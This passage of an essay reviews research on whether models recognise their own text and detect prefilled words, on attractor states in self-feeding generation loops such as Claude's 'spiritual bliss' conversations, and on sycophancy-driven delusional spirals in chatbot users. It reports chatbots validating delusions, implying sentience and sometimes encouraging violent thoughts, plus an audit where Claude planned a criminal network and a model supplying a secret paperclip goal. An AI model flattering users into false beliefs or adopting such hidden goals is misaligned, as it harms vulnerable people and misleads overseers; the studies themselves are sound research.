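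A model asked directly whether it wrote a text may be judging whether it could have written it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this on a post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, with about 30 one-sentence summaries per condition. The model gave a probability of about 85% that it had written its own summaries, a similar probability for its base model's summaries, and almost zero for human ones. When it had written a summary in the character of a pirate, it later gave only a 5% chance that it was the author. The "self" it recognised was therefore closer to the Assistant character than to the network that wrote the text.

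### Words put in a model's mouth

A person who edits a model's reply creates the opposite problem, because her words then appear in the transcript as the model's. Researchers do the same when they *prefill* a reply, writing its beginning and having the model continue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this.

They asked a model about harmless preferences, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether all its earlier words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged text it had written itself. Averaging the 35% detection rate with the 100% success on genuine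 text gives a balanced accuracy of about 68%, where chance is 50%. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

A model can also resist inserted text, returning to its usual answer, without detecting the insertion. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 28% of cases when the researchers planted a whole earlier reply. Across models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style mainly affected detection, while arguing against the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance.

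Some higher figures are less informative. When the inserted text described seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of such behaviour from that model, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Hidden formatting tags also revealed the source of some transcripts.

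G. and Lindsey found one way a model can check whether it wrote a piece of text. They asked Llama to think of a food and began its reply for it with "Haggis is". Llama often reported that these words had been prefilled. It stopped doing so when they replaced the network's stored representation of the question with one from a question about haggis. The model seems to have compared the text with the topic it had been preparing to write about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check their earlier intentions against what appears in their output.

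### Characters who discover that they are generated

Janus's GPT-3 characters worked out that they were living in generated text, but this doesn't establish that a base model can detect its own writing. As the section on Loom explained, Janus may have kept selecting branches with this theme. Many human authors have also written about characters who discover that they are in a book or a simulation, so a model can continue such a plot without any evidence about who wrote the text. A character's discovery is also different from an inference by the network, which could assign a high probability to machine authorship while all its characters remain unaware.

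Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related possibility, in which an accurately simulated person notices inconsistencies or improbable events and starts to act differently. For example, if a company used a simulated Bill Gates to make its decisions, he might realize from the questions what was happening. They add that a model could keep its characters from noticing.

Janus's stories show that GPT-3 could write such discoveries, and they suggest that it might do so more often after machine-written text. To test this, a researcher could collect pairs of openings with the same plot and similar quality, one written by a person and one by the model, and count how often characters make the discovery in unselected continuations. If the true rates were 1% after human text and 3% after machine text, about 770 continuations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance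 level. The same samples could show whether the writing also gets worse after machine text, which the recognition experiments above did not measure.

### Assistants that are supposed to be AIs

Developers train assistants to describe themselves as AIs, so these models already treat machine authorship as nearly certain when an assistant speaks in a transcript. Further clues can hardly raise the probability, but the models can still infer what kind of AI is speaking.

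Hubinger and colleagues wanted models to predict only humans, and recognised that this would produce chatbots that claim to be human. They suggested having the model predict a person pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the human answer as an AI's. The industry instead trained models to play an AI character directly. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure whether models trained this way would still behave as predictors. If they do, as Marks and colleagues argue, their safety depends on how closely they keep to their trained character and how easily a text can suggest a different one. For example, after a suggestive opening, Claude Opus 4 supplied a secret goal of making paperclips.

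A well-established character can also resist a misleading context. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues constructed, the assistant had boasted of identity theft and fraud in its earlier turns. When the user asked it to carry on, Claude Opus 4.5 said that it would not have written those replies and refused to help. The researchers chose this example because it was striking. When they asked models to continue conversations with replaced replies, the models almost never remarked on the change unprompted, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

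## Where long unattended loops settle

Suppose a program generates a story paragraph by paragraph, and nobody selects or edits. A paragraph about anything else has a 5% chance of leading to one about weddings, and a paragraph about weddings has a 0.5% chance of leading to one about something else. If a is the chance of entering the topic and b the chance of leaving it, a story that starts elsewhere is about weddings after n more paragraphs with probability

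a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ)

This gives 62% after 20 paragraphs and 91% in the long run. For a story that opens at a wedding, the figure is 94% after 20 paragraphs and falls toward the same 91%. The topic is an *attractor* because text from different starting points ends up there and mostly stays. Someone testing the model one paragraph at a time would see a wedding only once in 20 tries.

The long-run share depends only on how the chances of entering and leaving the topic compare. With a 5% chance of leaving, half of the text would be about weddings. With a 0.5% chance, each run of wedding paragraphs would last 200 paragraphs on average. A real model can write about many topics, and its chance of leaving one isn't constant. Repetition makes further repetition more likely, so a long run of wedding paragraphs probably lowers the chance of leaving.

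### Bugs and the number 97

Janus described attractors of this kind in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002, a post-trained relative of GPT-3, gave nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1. The reply was that there is no one answer to this question. The model often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. The base model, davinci, answered in many different ways.

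Janus then edited the reply and had the model continue at a temperature of zero. Changing one word near the start altered the middle of the reply but hardly changed the end. Next, Janus inserted a sentence about people who naively believe "mere shadows to be substance". The model incorporated it, then finished with exactly the same sentence as before, which left it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus needed several more edits to get a different ending, in which bugs probably were real. Janus found no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

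text-davinci-002 was also biased towards particular numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it had a strong bias towards 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42. Small changes to the wording usually left text-davinci-002's most likely answer the same. A completely different prompt could change it, often to 33 or 42, and the new number then had a probability of anywhere from 10% to 70%. When Janus had the model report the roll of a fair die, it was biased towards the highest number.

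A third case was a story in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired to defend its rights. In almost every continuation by text-davinci-002, the lawyer soon walked out. Janus doubted that the training data contained many such stories with that ending, and concluded that the narrowing had spread well beyond the kinds of text used in post-training.

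Raising the temperature did not undo it. At 1.4, the replies about bugs barely changed. At 1.9, they dissolved into word salad, but up to that point they were still heading for the same answer. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. The temperature formula then gives:

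| Temperature | Favourite token | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 90.7% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 1.9 | 38.6% | 10.2% | 51.2% |

By the time the most likely token no longer dominates, the nonsense tokens are together five times as likely as the sensible alternatives. Janus considered lowering the probabilities of only the very likely tokens instead, but some of them are likely for good reason, such as the second half of a word, so a program would need a way to identify which ones to lower.

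### Whether human feedback was to blame

Janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores the replies. The original title ended in "due to RLHF". Several people with knowledge of the matter told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction, apologised for spreading the mistake, and noted that nobody had objected during months of discussing the model with dozens of people. The observations still hold, but they aren't evidence of what RLHF does.

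Janus had other reasons to suspect it. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told Janus about a GPT model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever opening it received, the story ended at a wedding party. Usually the plot got there by sensible steps, but at least once the model broke off and began an unrelated story about a wedding in a new section. The account is second-hand, and Christiano said the team had only tried openings from a fiction dataset. A better documented case comes from an OpenAI paper on summarisation, in which a model trained too hard to maximise a score for summary quality wrote nearly all its summaries to one template, with the same spelling mistakes.

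In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared Janus's model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no preference for 97 in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, neither the base model nor the post-trained models had consistently higher entropy. The older model davinci also reproduced the story about the lawyer, who left in six of ten continuations at temperature 0.3. Three of the other four got stuck in repetition.

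The post also gives a theoretical reason to expect variety to survive. RLHF usually rewards a model for its score minus a penalty for moving away from the original distribution:

average reward − β × D(q‖p)

Here p is the distribution before RLHF, q is the distribution after it, D is the KL divergence discussed in the section on Loom, and β is the weight of the penalty. The post argues that a small divergence also keeps the entropy close to its value before RLHF.

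How much protection this offers depends on β. The distribution that maximises the expression multiplies the probability of each text by exp(reward / β) and rescales the result. Suppose that 1% of stories end at a wedding and that these stories earn one extra unit of reward. Their share rises to 7% when β is 0.5 and to more than 99% when β is 0.1.

Even complete collapse requires only a small change per token. Making every story end at a wedding takes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per story. Spread over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, too little to notice in a plot of next-token entropy. One commenter on the post made the same objection, that a model can choose freely among phrasings at every step while all its stories end the same way. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much worse than text-davinci-002 at Japanese poetry, with every poem sounding like a greeting card.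 The post's author had tried comparing whole continuations by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but gave up because similar continuations came out far apart.

The author later added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives an example of RLHF lowering entropy, but kept to the narrower claim that there is no strong argument for RLHF causing more collapse than other kinds of fine-tuning. The experiments roughly support that claim. They show, on a handful of prompts, that RLHF did not cause one famous example of collapse, and post-training in general remains the main suspected cause.

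### The telephone game

Janus restarted the model from edited text, so none of this involved a true loop. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built one in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, based on the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. A model receives a text written by a person and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then gets the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran six models on 20 starting texts, five times for each instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains.

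At each step, they measured how toxic, how positive, how difficult and how long the text was. For each property, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = I + s × initial

If each further 50 steps has the same effect, and s is between −1 and 1, the values converge on I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. A line of the same form fits the wedding story exactly. After 20 paragraphs, the chance of a wedding is 0.62 if the story started elsewhere and 0.94 if it started at one, so I is 0.62 and s is the difference, 0.32. The position is 0.91, as before, and the strength is 0.68.

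Looser instructions led to stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". Toxicity had the strongest attractor, which was close to zero. The positions of attractors often depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, whereas GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Results after a single step could also be misleading. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama 3 8B's was much less toxic.

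Strength in this sense measures how completely the starting text loses its influence on the chain. A program that ignored its input and printed a random page from a library would score 1 without favouring any subject. A straight-line fit also allows only one value where the chain can settle, but positivity in the Llama chains settled around two. The method therefore shows that the starting text loses its influence, but provides less information about how narrow a range of text the chains settle into.

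Chains can also end in a cycle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and ended up alternating between two versions.

### Two Claudes in conversation

The best-known attractor appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, its published report on testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and told them little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages containing only a stage direction for silence. Anthropic called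 this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Word counts from 200 such conversations show how uniform they were. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, 54 times on average. The averages for emoji are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation but appeared in only 16.5% of them, and one conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total.

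Later accounts often overstate the result. The system card gives a figure of 90–100% for discussions of consciousness and uses only the word "most" for the spiritual ending. Ko and Geiping apply the figure of over 90% to the whole progression, and the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* gives about 100%.

The card also reports that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the spiritual stage. Opus 4 also reached that stage within 50 turns in about 13% of automated audits, in which another model gives Claude tasks or roles and looks for bad behaviour. In one audit, Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and kill switches and finished with Buddhist verse.

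### Newer models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in less than 5% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the conversations between copies of Mythos Preview centred on the model's uncertainty about its own experience, and half of those between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 were about the conversation itself.

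The endings also changed. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations with Claude Opus 4.1 and in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the newer models still got stuck. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57% of conversations). Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why they couldn't end. In one, the two copies wrote a sonnet together, agreed on a final handshake and thanked each other for it, but then one of them sent another message.

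*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict the claim that bliss disappeared. It reports that dialogues between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss attractor in the first half and stayed there, as did those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. But *Worldviews* and Anthropic's study define bliss differently. In *Worldviews*, a judge model assigned each dialogue to one of six phases and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. An exchange of waving-hand emoji may well have counted as symbolic compression, whereas Anthropic put bare emoji exchanges in a separate category. The prompts may also have differed. But if the judge was right about even some of the spiritual dialogues, the tendency is not unique to Claude.

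### When different models talk

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and compared where the debates ended. When models debated copies of themselves, the debates started in a region shared by all the models, then moved towards a different region for each model. The same happened when neither side had a position to defend, and when they repeated selected debates with new random draws.

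One of their measures is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings, and treats any value above one as separation. But that average equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the ratio exceeds one for any two models. Two models with identical endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Repeated runs that return to the same region are better evidence, as is the overlap with Anthropic's findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the debate itself far more than any other model did, just as its free conversations were mostly about the conversation.

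When two different models debated, their endings were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. The figure was 68% for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly below zero for the pair Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping measured where each one ended on a line from its own usual ending (0) to its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, though nano appears in only one published pair.

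These values probably overstate the influence. A new run never ends exactly where the last one did, and this formula counts some of that random variation as movement towards the partner. A model with more erratic endings would therefore seem easier to influence. The 24% figure doesn't have this problem, because the variation affects both sides of that comparison.

The style scores show the influence more directly. Models that debated Haiku commented more on the debate than they did with copies of themselves. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite became more flattering. Gemini and Qwen tended to soften their opinions, whichever side they had, while some GPT debaters changed sides and Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

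### Why loops end where they do

The usual explanation for the bliss state is amplification. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to an image generator repeatedly copying its own pictures until a slight bias grows into a caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy of Claude returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If every reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the change between turns would be hard to notice, but the thirtieth reply would be more than four times as effusive as the first.

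Amplification explains how a weak tendency can dominate a long conversation, but not which tendency will. Ko and Geiping also found that models without an assigned side settled on a steady opinion and did not become more extreme, so agreement between copies doesn't amplify every tendency.

Post-training probably has a large effect on where a loop settles. Perez and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, and found that post-training moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. It also strengthened the attraction for toxicity but weakened it for difficulty. The loss of the bliss state between Claude generations also suggests that training matters, but Anthropic changes many things between generations and hasn't said which of them removed it.

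When a model has to continue a conversation between two AIs with no task, it may draw on web text, which contains plenty of mysticism and many stories in which AIs wonder whether they are conscious. This would help explain why models from four companies reach similar states. Training on one another's published conversations would also help explain it, and no experiment here distinguishes between the two explanations.

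Another possibility is that Claude seeks the state out, but when the copies could end the conversation, they did so before reaching it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it called them positive and joyous and thought such interactions should continue, but a model can approve of a state after reading about it without steering towards it.

That result suggests a simpler explanation of the last stage. The conversation is over after about seven turns, but the program keeps prompting the models for another reply. They have nothing left to say but goodbye, and because both are polite, they exchange shorter and shorter goodbyes until they are sending only folded-hands emoji. Mythos Preview's circular farewells and Opus 4.6's single emoji fit this explanation well. It works less well for the 13% of audits, where the other model was still trying to get something done.

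### Keeping a loop from settling

In the wedding example, a person who changes the subject every ten paragraphs cuts the average share of weddings from 91% to about 23%. But the interruption has to contain something new. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who only wrote "hi". After about seven confused turns, the model typically began a serial story and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to single emoji or a "hi" of its own.

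A definite task helps for the same reason. Texts stayed closer to their starting point when they were rephrased than when they were continued, and Opus 4's audits ended in bliss far less often than its free conversations did. A program can also let its agents stop when they have finished, which has no downside and would have prevented most of what made the Claude conversations famous.

Putting a different model on the other side works less reliably. The pair may settle into the patterns of whichever model changes less. Higher temperatures failed for Janus, and in the telephone game they made Llama 3 8B's output lose traces of the starting text faster when the task was to rephrase the text or take inspiration from it.

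Prompts can restore variety if they make a varied answer the likely continuation. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python program that prints a random number, it chose numbers fairly evenly. The model also described most letters of the alphabet as nearly the same arrangement of lines and rectangles until Janus supplied examples that described each letter differently. *Verbalized sampling* applies the same idea by asking for several answers at once, with a probability for each, instead of sampling one answer several times. A list of near-identical answers is an unlikely continuation, so the model tends to vary them. In a loop, a program could draw one answer from each list and continue from it. This was not tested in the loop experiments above. It would raise the chance of leaving a topic at each step, but the model could still drift back over a long run.

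Base models don't give the narrow answers that Janus found in text-davinci-002, but they can still settle into attractors. The base versions in the telephone game also converged, and davinci often repeated itself.

A Loom user can avoid an attractor much more easily than she can escape one. If she reads five continuations of each paragraph and rejects weddings whenever she can, the story turns to a wedding only when all five continuations do, which happens about once in three million paragraphs. Once a wedding has begun, each batch of five has only a 2.5% chance of containing a way out, so she does better to go back to the last paragraph before it, where 95% of continuations lead elsewhere. This works only if she notices the turn, which is easy with a wedding but harder in a conversation that grows a little warmer with every reply, because it doesn't go wrong at any single paragraph.

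## What the loop does to the person in it

In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus base their case for safety largely on human control. They define the human as "the only one steering" such a system, whereas an AI agent would have its own preferences. But the person also reads the generated text and believes some of it before writing the next prompt.

### Who is steering

In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher David Krueger raised what he considered the most fundamental objection, that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who joins such a system still controls it. The discussion considered three outcomes: the person is in control, the machine is in control, or the result is something in between. Another commenter expected a failure to look less like a power struggle and more like an "emergent goal structure" that neither part had before. For example, the writer of the accident report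 likes surprises, and the model continues any subject already in the text. After fifty choices, the report may be about a conspiracy that she never planned and that the model would rarely have produced without her.

According to a further comment, the claim about steering is false unless qualified, because some of the steering happens inside the model. The writer can only choose from what the model offers. If the kind of continuation she would have liked best makes up 3% of the model's output, a batch of five has a 14% chance of containing one. In the other 86% of batches, she chooses freely among other continuations and never learns what was missing.

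"Cyborgism" admits that its followers might build a system in which the human is not the source of agency, and asks for a more formal account of what agency is. Even without that account, researchers could roughly measure how much the person and the model each influence the text. They could give several people the same opening and the same model, then give one person several models. If the finished texts differ more between models than between people, the models have more influence than the people.

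### How a belief grows between prompts

Suppose a man suspects that his manager is reading his messages, and asks a chatbot whether a certain remark proves it. The reply builds on the suspicion in his question, perhaps by explaining how a manager could get access. Each new prompt starts from the last reply, so now that he has an explanation as well as a suspicion, he asks what the manager intends to do.

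Closing the chat doesn't end this, because he can open a new one the next day and describe the spying as a fact.

Janus's account of GPT-3 describes a welcome version of the same loop. Janus recalls that the stories' questions and revelations "filled my mind even when I was away from the machine", partly because they were increasingly about the machine. Those thoughts then influenced which continuations Janus kept. The loop ended in a useful program, which was much easier to check than a suspicion about a manager because Janus could run it.

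### An agreeable chatbot and an ideal reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement alone could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident in it. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time, and reports one of them.

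An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it correctly. With probability π, the bot is sycophantic instead and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making it up if necessary. The bot does not steer her toward any predetermined opinion.

In the simplest version, the user takes every report as impartial. By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in one direction or the other. If reports for the false claim outnumber reports against it by n, her probability for the false claim is

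1.5ⁿ / (1 + 1.5ⁿ)

This is 60% for n = 1, 88% for n = 5 and just over 99% for n = 12. Chandra and colleagues call a conversation a catastrophic spiral if she ever reaches 99% confidence in the false claim. The more she believes the claim, the more often she voices it, and the more often a sycophantic bot confirms it.

With an impartial bot, these settings lead to a spiral in less than 1% of conversations. The rate rises to about 30% at π = 0.5 and 50% at π = 1, where the replies no longer depend on the truth. The paper cites a 2025 estimate of π between 50% and 70% for leading models. A bot that made up evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that made it up to agree, so in the simulation agreement does harm beyond the false statements themselves.

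Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first restricts the bot to true evidence but lets it choose which piece to report. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. At π = 0.5, the chance of a spiral falls from about 30% to below 7%, which is still well above the impartial bot's rate.

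The second remedy is for the user to know that the bot may be sycophantic and to estimate π as she goes along. Spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they remained more common than with an impartial bot. Above that, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. Even the two remedies together did not bring the rate of spirals down to the impartial bot's level. With an informed user, the truthful sycophant did more damage than the lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

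The user in the simplest version updates her beliefs ideally but trusts a bot that she shouldn't. The version with an informed user addresses that problem, but neither user can ask a friend or look anything up, and neither gets tired or lonely. The simulation shows that agreement can cause false certainty under these assumptions, but not how often it does in real people.

### Logs of delusional spirals

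*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. About four fifths of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the logs. Its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, and agreement was poor for some categories.

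The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The intimacy may have kept people talking, or people having long conversations may have become more intimate.

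Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% in one passage and 33% elsewhere. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of them. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

Two of the cases are close to cyborgist practice. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, pasted it into a series of new conversations, and kept revising it. Opening a new chat normally clears the model's earlier text from the context, but this user put it back every time.

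*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the same 19 people's logs to find out who influenced whom. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots could influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot could not affect the user. However, a cause outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could also make one side's messages predict the other's.

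All 19 logs come from people whose experience went badly, so Moore and colleagues can't say how common such spirals are, or whether the same patterns appear in long conversations that harm nobody. They describe their results as correlations.

### What clinical reports can establish

Case reports add medical detail but seldom separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur and a week of total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, including chatbot replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can have physical causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after he developed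 psychosis. The chatbot can't have caused his first symptoms, but it may have made them harder to treat.

Counts of cases have the same weakness. According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have had symptoms anyway, and the estimate has no comparison group of similar non-users.

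*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that this evidence can suggest mechanisms but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". For the same reason, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis". It adds that most of the cases involve delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis often includes.

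*AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that earlier patients believed that radio or television was sending them messages. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot answers when someone describes his theory. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that months of affirmation can reinforce a person's beliefs and may also change their general sense of what is real. That would make the damage harder to repair by correcting one false claim at a time.

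### Ordinary conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how common such patterns are. They looked for three ways an assistant could disempower a user: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing the user's moral judgements, and taking over decisions that depend on the user's values.

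Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript contained signs, such as confronting a supposed conspirator, that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

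The assistant seldom made up facts. More often it validated what the user already believed. The user then built on the reply, so most of these cases escalated as the conversation went on. Requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually stayed at the same level. Some users sent the assistant's messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and shown signs of regret, so ratings can reveal harm only after the user has noticed it.

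The study covers one company's users, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. They also can't tell whether Claude changed a person's beliefs or the person already held them. Experiments provide better evidence on milder effects. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites findings that sycophantic chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and increase their overconfidence.

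### When many writers use the same model

People's ideas can also become more alike, even if none of the ideas is false. Suppose 5% of writers would think of a certain plot on their own, but it appears in 40% of the model's continuations. A writer who reads five continuations then has a 92% chance of seeing that plot. If half of the writers who see it choose it, then even though every writer chose freely, 46% of the stories will use it.

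*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but their ideas were more alike across the group. This was apparently because the model suggested similar ideas to different people.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote creative metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that refined their own ideas. AI-generated ideas made the metaphors less varied as a group, while refinement preserved their variety, including the extra variety that the non-native speakers contributed.

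This is stronger evidence of cause than the chat logs provide, because the researchers varied the kind of help. Individual writers also have a reason to accept the model's ideas, which generally improved their ratings a little, even though the group's writing becomes less varied.

None of this research tested Loom. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most earlier studies the person controlled the text and the AI made suggestions. Its own experiment places a person at different stages of a chain of AI writers. A Loom user instead chooses from the model's proposals at every paragraph. The shared plot suggests that her choices protect variety only if her taste differs from other writers' and the model offers her enough alternatives.

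### Immersion and lost sleep

Cyborgists discussed the psychological risks before most of these studies existed. In the comments on "Cyborgism", a user called Flipnash, who had used branching in a similar way, described a state with no barrier between the generated text and their own thoughts. Flipnash compared it to a game in which the player stops noticing the controller. In this state, anything a character said could hurt, which is a risk because a model can generate almost any text.

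Flipnash also warned about lost sleep, especially among people who feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe, and about models that continue a despairing line of thought for as long as the user does. Another commenter had the opposite experience and felt most like themselves when writing with an AI. These are a few personal reports, and nobody has counted how many Loom users have had either experience.

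Janus agreed that the practice was psychologically risky and thought that only healthy and resilient people should take it up, but considered attachment less likely than in a chat with one stable character. Seeing several completions at once also helped Janus, because it showed that each was "just one among an inexhaustible array of possible worlds". A cruel remark in one branch loses some of its force next to four branches without it. Janus was still affected by text that felt true, and had designed interfaces to encourage the immersion that Flipnash described.

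### Whether branches protect the writer

None of the studies above tests Janus's reply. The logs come from chats, and the user in Chandra and colleagues' study sees only one report per round. Researchers could test the reply by having people explore a doubtful claim, randomly assigning them to see one continuation or five, and measuring their confidence in the claim before the session and a week later.

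The protection depends on the branches disagreeing. If a base model supports the writer's theory in half of its continuations, all five options in a batch will support it only 3% of the time. With an assistant that agrees 95% of the time, all five will support it 77% of the time. She might then count five agreeing replies as five pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same biased model. If she updated like the trusting user in the simulation, a single batch would take her from 50% to 88%.

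Selection can also remove the disagreement. Suppose 40% of a base model's continuations support her theory, and the theory is false. A batch of five still contains at least one supporting continuation 92% of the time. If she always keeps that one, she gives herself the same agreement a sycophantic chatbot would give her. She does see the other four, as Janus points out, but they are never fed back into the context. When she rereads the finished path a month later, she finds almost nothing except support.

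A base model isn't trained to please the writer, but it does continue the document it is given. If that document reads like the work of a believer, the continuation will probably express more conviction. Disagreement is still easier to find among a base model's branches than in an agreeable assistant's replies, but the writer has to look for it and give it weight.

### Safeguards and their support

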